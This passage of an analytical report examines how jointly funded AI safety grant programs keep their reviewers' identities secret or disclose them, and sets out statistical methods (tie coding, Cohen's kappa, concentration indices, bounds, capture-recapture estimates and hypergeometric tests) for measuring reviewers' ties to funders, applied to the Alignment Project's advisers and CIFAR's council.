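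Which records are public also depends on the funder's legal form. NSF's call named the Good Ventures Foundation and Open Philanthropy Project LLC as its partners. A private foundation has to file a public tax return, but an ordinary limited liability company doesn't. A researcher who searched only for Open Philanthropy's return could wrongly conclude that it had made no grants.

### When several funders hold the records

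Joint funding can make records public or inaccessible, depending on who runs the program. When a private funder gives money to a program run by a public agency, some of the funder's correspondence becomes a public record, as happened when Open Philanthropy joined NSF. The public may gain very little access to records if a public body joins a program run by private organizations.

The multi-agent safety call is the clearest case. ARIA is the only government body among its five funders, and it is exempt from freedom of information law. Outsiders therefore can't use such laws to get the funders' records of who judged the proposals, even though the program uses public money. Winners at public universities may have to release their award letters, but the universities wouldn't normally know who the reviewers were.

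The Alignment Project has the opposite arrangement, with British, Canadian and Australian public bodies among its backers. All three countries have access-to-information laws, so someone whose request the British department refused could try Canada or Australia. This would work only if the institute had sent the reviewers' names to public bodies there, and even then, both countries protect information that a foreign government has shared in confidence. The companies in the coalition may hold copies of the same documents but have no duty to disclose them to the public.

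### Should programs name their reviewers?

One argument for secrecy is that reviewers fear retaliation. In the Henkes' case, the D.C. Circuit accepted evidence that reviewers would be less candid if applicants knew who they were, and that many would refuse to review at all. Some of that evidence came from NSF program staff, who had an interest in defending their own procedure, but their reasoning was sound. Scientists take turns as reviewers and applicants, so someone who gives a harsh review this year may need the applicant's good opinion next year. The court also noted that many scientific specialties are small, as AI safety is.

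The NSF Office of Inspector General's *Closeout Memorandum* describes an older case of unwanted contact. Staff had given about 100 panelists a list of everyone serving on nine or ten panels meeting at the same time. Soon after returning home, one panelist got an email from someone he knew only by reputation, asking what he thought of NSF's review process. He suspected that they disagreed about their shared subject, education reform. The email was hardly harassment, but it bothered him enough to complain.

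Supporters of disclosure argue that secrecy also hides bias. In an appeal at the Department of Energy (2019), a requester wanted reviewers' names to look for conflicts of interest. The office that held the names replied that disappointed applicants could use them to track the reviewers down. The names could probably be used for both purposes.

The best evidence that publishing reviewers' names is workable comes from NIH, which has done so for more than 20 years and still fills its committees. But NIH committees are large, averaging 30 reviewers in Li's data, so an applicant who sees the roster can't easily tell who wrote a particular review. Publishing the names on a panel of three would make each review's writer much easier to identify.

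Secrecy also protects reviewers only from applicants, not from any funder whose staff sit in on panel meetings.

Programs have several options between naming everyone and naming no one. They could publish the names after the awards, which would prevent lobbying during the review but not resentment afterwards. They could also combine the reviewers from all their panels into one list. Suppose a round has 40 reviewers and three of them read each proposal. An applicant who picked a name at random would have a 7.5 percent chance of finding one of their own reviewers. But if only four of the 40 knew the applicant's subject, three of those four probably wrote the reviews. A small program would do better to wait and publish a list that covers several rounds.

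EMSL, a research facility, already does something similar. Its *Proposal Review Panel Members for Biosystems Dynamics and Design Science Research* lists some of the people who served on its panels in the past five years and states that they may not be reviewing in the current round. This protects reviewers well, but outsiders can't use the incomplete list to calculate what share of reviewers had ties to a funder.

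A program could publish the share of its reviewers who have ties to its funders without naming them. It would ask reviewers about these ties and then report, for example, that 11 of 36 had at least one. Outsiders would have to trust the count, so an auditor or a Committee of Visitors should check it against the names. This would answer the main question about funders' networks with almost no loss of privacy for reviewers, and it is hard to see a good reason for a publicly funded program to refuse.

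Publishing reviewers' names is much easier to arrange before a round than after it. The Henkes lost because NSF had already promised its reviewers confidentiality. A new program could tell reviewers when it invites them that it will publish their names in two years, without showing who reviewed which proposal. Some would decline, and the program would learn how many refuse to serve under those conditions.

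### Records for each program

| Program | Who holds the reviewer list | Information law | What outsiders can find or request | What is likely to stay hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | NSF | US Freedom of Information Act | Advisory committee entries, meeting notices, Committee of Visitors reports, the agreement and emails with co-funders | Who reviewed which proposal |
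| AI Safety Fund | Presumably its managers: the Meridian Institute, then the Frontier Model Forum | None | CVs, news items, tax filings | Committee members and their conflicts, unless the fund publishes them |
| Systemic AI Safety Grants | Probably EPSRC, Innovate UK and the UK AI Security Institute | UK Freedom of Information Act | The panel leader's name; totals on request | Names of most of the 150-plus external reviewers |
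| Alignment Project | Very probably the UK AI Security Institute's parent department | UK Freedom of Information Act; Canadian and Australian laws for any copies held there | Advisers' names; totals and the funders' part in scoring, on request | Names of sponsors and outside reviewers |
| Multi-agent call | The joint funders | None that reaches the funders, since ARIA is exempt | CVs, staff pages, grant databases | Who read the proposals |
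| ARIA's own programs | ARIA | Exempt | Programme directors' names, the written procedure | Outside reviewers' names and scores |

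## Measuring the makeup of a reviewer pool

An outsider with even a partial list of reviewers' names can estimate what kinds of people a program relied on and whether they had unusually many ties to its funders. The arithmetic is easy, but settling the definitions before looking at the results is hard, because a small change in them can double the estimate.

### People, seats or reviews

An analyst can count each reviewer once, once for each panel they sit on, or once for each proposal they read. Suppose a program has 20 reviewers and two panels. Four of the reviewers have ties to a co-funder, sit on both panels and read 15 proposals each. The other 16 each sit on one panel and read five proposals.

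| Unit | With a tie | Total | Share with a tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4 | 20 | 20% |
| Seats | 8 | 24 | 33% |
| Reviews | 60 | 140 | 43% |

Counting people is best for studying recruitment, while counting reviews is best for studying influence on the scores. Outsiders can rarely count reviews because programs keep reviewer assignments confidential, so they usually count people, or panel seats if the funder publishes a roster for each meeting.

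The count should also be separate for each stage of the competition. For example, if six of 10 first-stage screeners and three of 30 panelists have ties, the share with ties is 60 percent among screeners and 10 percent on the panel, but 23 percent (nine of 40) when the stages are combined. The screeners' share matters much more than the panel's if the screeners make most of the rejections, as they probably did in the Alignment Project.

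### Rules for coding ties

Coding means turning the contents of CVs and grant databases into a fixed set of answers. The rules below would suit a jointly funded AI safety program.

| Question | Rule | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| What is the cutoff date? | The day the program invited the reviewer or, if that is unknown, the deadline for proposals | A later grant can't have affected recruitment |
| How far back do ties count? | Five years | Old ties probably matter less |
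| Which funders count? | Those that had joined the program by the cutoff date | Late funders had no part in choosing earlier reviewers |
| Which ties count? | Grants to the reviewer or their research group, jobs, board seats and advisory posts | These connect the funder to the person |
| Does a grant to the reviewer's employer count? | Yes for a small nonprofit, no for a university | A professor may never have heard of a grant to another department |
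| Does money passed through another body count? | Only if the co-funder chose the recipient | NSF, not Open Philanthropy, picked the winners in Safe Learning-Enabled Systems |
| When is the answer "no"? | Only after the coder has found a full CV and searched the funders' grant lists; otherwise it is "unknown" | A short biography may leave out grants |

The five-year window is arbitrary, so it is worth repeating the count with three-year and ten-year windows to see how much the share depends on that choice.

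The coder also assigns each reviewer one main employer, so that the shares of academics, company researchers and other groups add up to 100 percent, and treats any second job as a possible tie. Some AI professors also run companies, and a coder who copies affiliations from papers can easily miss these second jobs. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) found that five of a policy paper's 17 authors had company affiliations the paper didn't disclose. The five included a vice president at Meta and cofounders of several AI firms.

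Two people should code every reviewer separately, then report how often they agreed. Suppose they code 20 reviewers and agree that six have ties and 11 don't. Of the other three, two have ties according to only the first coder, and one has a tie according to only the second. The coders agree on 17 of 20, or 85 percent.

Some of that agreement would happen by luck. The first coder found ties for 40 percent of the reviewers and the second for 35 percent. If they had handed out their answers at random in those proportions, they would have agreed about 0.40 × 0.35 + 0.60 × 0.65 = 53 percent of the time. A common measure called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

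kappa = (0.85 − 0.53) / (1 − 0.53) ≈ 0.68

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Correcting for chance matters most when ties are rare. If one coder finds one tie among 20 reviewers and the other finds none, they agree on 95 percent of them, but kappa is zero because they never agreed on a tie. Coders should calculate kappa before they discuss their disagreements, since afterwards they will agree on nearly everything.

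### Shares and concentration

Suppose a panel of 20 has 10 academics, five company researchers, three agency program officers and two people from philanthropic networks. A concentration index adds up the squares of the groups' shares:

*H* = 0.50² + 0.25² + 0.15² + 0.10² = 0.345

Economists use the same index to measure how far a few firms dominate a market. Here it is the chance that two reviewers drawn at random from the panel, with repeats allowed, belong to the same group. It ranges from 0.25, when all four groups are the same size, to 1, when everyone is in one group. Dividing 1 by the index gives 2.9, so this panel is about as varied as one split evenly among three groups.

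The index is the same whichever group is largest. If the panel had 10 company researchers and five academics, *H* would still be 0.345, so each group's share should always be reported beside it. The index also depends on how finely the coder divides the groups. A panel of 20 professors from 20 universities has an index of 1 when grouped by type of employer but 0.05 when grouped by individual employer.

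The share of reviewers with a funder tie needs to be reported separately, because a panel can be evenly split among the four groups even if one foundation has funded every member. It also helps to report this share for each co-funder. The co-funder shares can add up to more than the overall share, since one reviewer may have ties to several co-funders.

### When some names are missing

Suppose a program had 20 reviewers, but outsiders have identified only 12, five of whom have a tie to a funder. Reporting 42 percent (5 of 12) as the share for the whole pool assumes that the eight unidentified reviewers resemble the 12 known ones, which nobody has checked.

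A safer method is to work out the lowest and highest possible shares. If none of the missing eight has a tie, the share is 5/20, or 25 percent. If all eight do, it is (5 + 8)/20, or 65 percent. The true share lies between these bounds if the coding is right.

Reviewers whose names are known but whose ties are unclear widen the range in the same way. If five of the 12 have ties, four do not and three are unclear, the upper bound rises to (5 + 3 + 8)/20, or 80 percent. The lower bound counts only the people coded "yes," and the upper bound counts everyone except those coded "no."

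In this example, each additional reviewer a researcher identifies and codes narrows the range by five points, whether or not that reviewer has a tie. A researcher with a wide range should therefore look for more names or more complete CVs before trying more sophisticated statistical methods.

### Abdalla and Abdalla's study of computer science faculty

Abdalla and Abdalla (2020), in *The Grey Hoodie Project*, coded ties to companies in much this way, though they studied professors rather than grant reviewers. They took the computer science faculty lists of MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto and kept the 267 professors in tenure-track research posts.

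They chose 14 large technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, after discussions and a vote that included other people. For each professor, they then recorded yes, no or unknown for whether the professor had won a grant or award from any of these companies, whether a company had paid for any of their doctoral or postdoctoral training, and whether they had ever worked for one, even as an intern or consultant.

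The last column below shows the bounds applied to their counts. "Any tie" means a yes to at least one of the three questions. The ethics group is professors with at least one paper on the ethics or social effects of AI between January 2015 and April 2020.

| Group and question | Yes | No | Unknown | Share of known cases | Bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All faculty, company grant or award | 77 | 72 | 118 | 52% | 29–73% |
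| All faculty, any tie | 125 | 23 | 119 | 84% | 47–91% |
| AI faculty, company grant or award | 48 | 35 | 52 | 58% | 36–74% |
| AI ethics faculty, company grant or award | 19 | 14 | 16 | 58% | 39–71% |
| AI ethics faculty, any tie | 32 | 1 | 16 | 97% | 65–98% |

Abdalla and Abdalla wrote that a majority of AI ethics faculty, 58 percent, looked to these companies for money. The bounds show that this could be false, because the answer was unknown for 16 of the 49 people. A majority did have some tie, even if none of the unknown cases did. (They also reported the yeses as a share of all faculty, which is the same as the lower bound.)

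Expanding the definition of a tie from grants and awards to include training and past jobs raised the share of known cases from 52 to 84 percent. The definition also had no time limit, so an internship 20 years earlier counted as much as a current grant. The stated reason was that repeated exposure to a company's views might influence people without their noticing. Having no limit suits a study of a whole field's relationship with industry, but a count of funder ties in a grant program needs one, or nearly everyone senior will have a tie.

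Even the upper bounds may be too low. Abdalla and Abdalla treated a published CV as complete, so they counted a professor who left out a company grant as a "no," and the bounds allow only for professors whose funding was unknown. They didn't report a check by a second coder, which might have caught other mistakes. In their table of AI faculty with any tie, the rows for Stanford and Berkeley repeat the figures for ethics faculty, and the rows don't add up to the total. They offered to share their data, so another researcher could presumably correct the table.

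They said missing information was their biggest obstacle and wanted every researcher to post a full funding history online. Papers are another source, because many of them list their funders. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) used such records and found that industry funded 9 percent of papers at top AI conferences in 2022, up from 0.6 percent in 1998. This is compatible with the much higher figure of 52 percent for professors, because a professor who has ever received a company award counts as industry-funded, even though most of that professor's papers may have had other funding. The 2025 study also classed 53 percent of machine learning papers as not funded, but some of those probably just lacked a funding statement.

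### Estimating the size of a pool from two lists

The bounds require the total number of reviewers, which some programs don't publish. The overlap between two incomplete lists of reviewers can provide an estimate. Biologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch some, mark them, release them and see how many of the next catch have marks.

Suppose a search of CVs turns up 30 people who reviewed for a program in a given round, and a search of university news pages turns up 20. Six people are on both lists. Six of the 20 is 30 percent, which suggests that the CV search found about 30 percent of the whole pool. If 30 people are 30 percent of the pool, the pool has 100 people:

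*N* = (30 × 20) / 6 = 100

The lists contain 44 different people between them, so about 56 would still be missing.

With so few names in common, the estimate is rough. If the pool had 100 people, chance could easily make the overlap four or eight instead of six, and the estimate would be 150 or 75. A standard correction for small samples adds 1 to both list sizes and to the overlap, then subtracts 1 from the result, which gives 92. If a coder misses that "J. Smith" and "Jane Smith" are the same person, the overlap falls to five and the estimate rises to 120.

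The method works only if the lists are independent, meaning that people on one list are as likely as anyone else to be on the other. Lists of reviewers would often fail this condition because, for example, a famous professor is more likely both to have a detailed CV online and to appear in university news. The lists then overlap too much, and the estimate comes out too low. In an extreme case, half of the pool might be company engineers who never mention reviewing anywhere. Neither search could find them, so the estimate of 100 would cover only half of a real pool of 200.

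Lists can also overlap too little. If one came from university websites and the other from company staff pages, hardly anyone would be on both. An overlap of two would give an estimate of 300, and an overlap of zero would give no estimate. A third list helps detect these problems, because each pair of lists should give a similar estimate. If the three estimates are 60, 100 and 300, at least two of the lists are probably related.

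When a program publishes its total number of reviewers, that figure is nearly always better than an estimate from CVs. The UK institute, for instance, reported more than 150 external reviewers for the Systemic AI Safety Grants.

### Comparing the panel with the qualified field

A researcher can judge whether a panel has unusually many ties to co-funders by comparing it with a random draw from the qualified field. Suppose 40 of the 200 people in the field have such a tie, as do five of the 12 known reviewers.

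Twelve people drawn at random would include 12 × 40/200 = 2.4 people with ties on average. The chance of drawing exactly *k* such people is:

P(*k*) = C(40, *k*) × C(160, 12 − *k*) / C(200, 12)

C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* people from *a*. The formula counts the ways to pick *k* people with ties and the rest without, then divides by the number of ways to pick any 12 people.

| People with ties among 12 | Chance |
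|---|---|
| 0 | 6.3% |
| 1 | 20.3% |
| 2 | 29.0% |
| 3 | 24.4% |
| 4 | 13.3% |
| 5 or more | 6.6% |

The spreadsheet formula =1-HYPGEOM.DIST(4,12,40,200,TRUE) gives the last figure. A fair draw would produce five or more ties about 7 percent of the time. That many ties is a reason to look more closely, but not grounds for an accusation, because someone who checked 15 fairly chosen panels should expect to find one like this.

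A draw of 12 reviewers would also include at least one person with a tie 94 percent of the time, so finding just one grantee of a funder on a panel means almost nothing. Studies of papers can have the same problem. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025), a study of research on language processing, counts a paper as an industry paper if at least one author works in industry. If a fifth of all authors worked in industry and teams formed at random, 67 percent of papers with five authors would count as industry papers.

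The result depends heavily on who is counted as part of the field. If the call was mainly about language models, perhaps only 80 of the 200 people know enough about them. If 30 of the 40 people with ties are among those 80, a random 12 would include 4.5 of them on average, and five or more 49 percent of the time, so the same panel would look ordinary. If the field were instead 1,000 computer scientists, 50 of them with ties, a random 12 would include five or more in fewer than one draw in 5,000.

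| Qualified field | People with ties | Expected among 12 | Chance of 5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50 | 0.6 | Under 0.02% |
| 200 | 40 | 2.4 | 6.6% |
| 80 | 30 | 4.5 | 49% |

In Abdalla and Abdalla's study, among faculty whose funding was known, 58 percent of those in AI ethics had won company money, the same share as in AI and more than the 52 percent in computer science as a whole. Abdalla and Abdalla included the AI group because they suspected that companies' general interest in AI might explain the higher rate among ethics faculty.

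Researchers should define the field they will compare the panel with before they code the panel, or they will be tempted to pick the definition that gives the answer they expected. The topics in the call for proposals are a reasonable guide. For the Alignment Project, a field limited to language-model specialists would be too narrow, because the call also sought economists and mathematicians. A narrow field can also hide a funder's influence. If one foundation trained most of the specialists in a topic, a panel full of its grantees will match the field.

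Coding 200 people is a lot of work, but a random sample is often enough. If 10 of 50 sampled people have ties, the share in the field is probably within about 10 points of 20 percent. The coders should apply the same rules to the sample as to the panel. If they search panelists' histories more thoroughly, they will find more ties on the panel for that reason alone.

The calculation also treats the 12 known reviewers as a random sample of the 20 on the panel, which they may not be. Suppose outsiders can identify 90 percent of reviewers with ties, perhaps because foundations publicize their grantees' work, but only 50 percent of the others. Then the five known reviewers with ties represent 5/0.9, or between five and six people, and the seven without ties represent 7/0.5, or 14 people. About 28 percent of the whole panel would have ties, rather than 42 percent. If outsiders could instead identify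 only 45 percent of reviewers with ties and 80 percent of the rest, the same method would give an estimate of about 56 percent.

If none of the eight missing reviewers has a tie, the panel has five people with ties out of 20, and a random draw of 20 from the field of 200 would include at least five 37 percent of the time. If all eight have ties, the panel has 13, and fewer than one random draw in 50,000 would include that many. The data fit both an ordinary panel and an extraordinary one, so the 7 percent figure is of little use until someone identifies more of the missing reviewers.

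### The Alignment Project's advisers

None of the jointly funded programs appears to have published a full list of the people who scored its proposals. But the Alignment Project named its seven advisers, so the method can at least be tested on them.

Bengio, Goldwasser, Kolter, Lincoln and Mattar are mainly professors, Shlegeris runs a nonprofit, and Levine works at a company. The concentration index is (5/7)² + (1/7)² + (1/7)² = 0.55. However, Levine's category is uncertain. The UK government called Levine a research scientist at Google DeepMind, but the UK AI Security Institute gives the title as "visiting research scientist," which often means a main job elsewhere. If that job is at a university, the board has six academics and the index rises to 0.76.

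For funder ties, the cutoff date is July 30, 2025, when the institute launched the project and named the board. Two advisers had documented ties to the project's founding backers. Schmidt Sciences (2025) described Kolter as one of its AI safety grantees and said it had also supported Bengio's AI safety research. Schmidt Sciences was founded in 2024, so both ties fall within five years of the cutoff. Bengio also held an AI chair at the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), another founding backer, and co-directed one of its research programs, according to CIFAR's *Government of Canada announces Canadian AI Safety Institute* (2024).

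The cutoff date excludes Kolter's tie to OpenAI because OpenAI joined the coalition later. OpenAI (2024) appointed Kolter to its board in August 2024, and the OpenAI Foundation has since named Kolter as chair of its safety committee. Using the February 2026 list of funders would add this tie but wouldn't change the number of advisers with ties to funders, because Kolter already counts through Schmidt Sciences.

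According to the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, Redwood Research had received more than $9.4 million from Open Philanthropy and nearly $1.3 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund by July 2022. These grants don't give Shlegeris a tie to a funder of the Alignment Project, because neither organization backs it. Open Philanthropy co-funded Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, so its grants within the time window would have given him a tie in that program.

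The funders' announcements don't show whether Shlegeris, Goldwasser, Levine, Lincoln or Mattar had other ties to the backers. Under the rules above, a coder using only those announcements would have to mark all five as unknown. The share of advisers with a tie is therefore between 29 percent (two of seven) and 100 percent. Spending an afternoon checking the five advisers' CVs and the backers' grant lists would probably narrow this range a great deal.

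Whether two Schmidt Sciences grantees out of seven is unusual depends partly on how many people were qualified. The organization had funded 27 projects through its AI safety program by then. If each project had one lead researcher, and all 27 were among 200 qualified people, seven people picked at random would include two or more grantees 24 percent of the time. With 1,000 qualified people, the chance falls to 1.4 percent. These figures are only illustrations, since projects can have several leaders and Schmidt Sciences didn't specify which program had supported Bengio. Advisory boards also aren't chosen at random. The institute and Schmidt Sciences were both looking for prominent researchers, and there aren't many of those.

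### CIFAR's research council

CIFAR has published a more useful roster. It runs a research program for the Canadian AI Safety Institute, and a council advises the program. The program also paid for four Canadian projects in the Alignment Project (Brooks, 2026, *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*).

The advisory council also judges proposals. In CIFAR's *Catalyst Projects on Sociotechnical Considerations in AI Safety* (2025), a call for research led by social scientists and humanities scholars, the council and external experts were to evaluate the applications. Potential social impact counted for 35 percent of the score, and originality and significance for 25 percent.

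*CAISI Research Program at CIFAR announces council membership* (Brooks, 2025) lists 11 members. Six are professors, three are staff of Canada's national AI institutes, one works for the government's National Research Council, and one works for CIFAR. None works mainly for a company. Five of the professors hold CIFAR's AI chairs, so with the CIFAR employee, at least six of the 11 members (55 percent) have a tie to CIFAR. Counting jobs at the three institutes, which are CIFAR's partners in Canada's national AI strategy, would raise the number to nine.

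This number may be high only because the chairs are common among qualified Canadians. Three of the four researchers whose Alignment Project work CIFAR funded also hold one. That could be because most good candidates have a chair or because CIFAR favors its own chairholders, and four grants are far too few to tell which. A proper test would count the chairholders among all Canadian researchers who could have served on the council.

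Sorting members by employer also leaves out their fields, which matter here because the call required researchers from certain fields to lead the projects. Of the six professors, only Catherine Régis, who works on law, and Geoffrey Rockwell, who works on philosophy and media, come from those fields. An applicant in sociology or history might care more about that than about who holds a CIFAR chair.

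| | Alignment Project advisers | CIFAR's research council |
|---|---|---|
| Named members | 7 | 11 |
| Academics | 5 | 6 |
| Company researchers | 1 | 0 |
| Staff of nonprofits and AI institutes | 1 | 3 |
| Government and CIFAR staff | 0 | 2 |
| Concentration index | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| Funders counted | Backers at the launch | CIFAR only |
| Members with a documented tie | 2 | 6 |
| Members with ties unknown | 5 | 5 |
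| Share with a tie | 29–100% | 55–100% |

### Why these figures don't describe the scoring panels

The UK AI Security Institute assigned the Alignment Project's full proposals to a panel, and its published rules give the advisers no part in scoring. The two groups probably differed in their ties to funders. The advisers may have had more, because institutions choose advisers partly for their reputations and well-known researchers attract more grants. But the panelists may have had more if the institute found many of them through its funders.

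Even if all seven advisers had served on the panel, their names would be little evidence of its overall makeup. If the panel had 30 members and two had documented ties, the share of members with ties could be anywhere from 7 to 100 percent.

The council is closer to a real panel because its members evaluate proposals. But the call was for a separate Canadian competition, with funding expected for up to six projects, and Brooks doesn't report who chose the four projects that CIFAR funded in the Alignment Project. CIFAR announced the council eight months before that call opened, so the membership may have changed. The external experts are anonymous, and the ties of five council members are unknown. If there were nine external experts, the share of all 20 evaluators with a tie to CIFAR could be anywhere from 30 to 100 percent.
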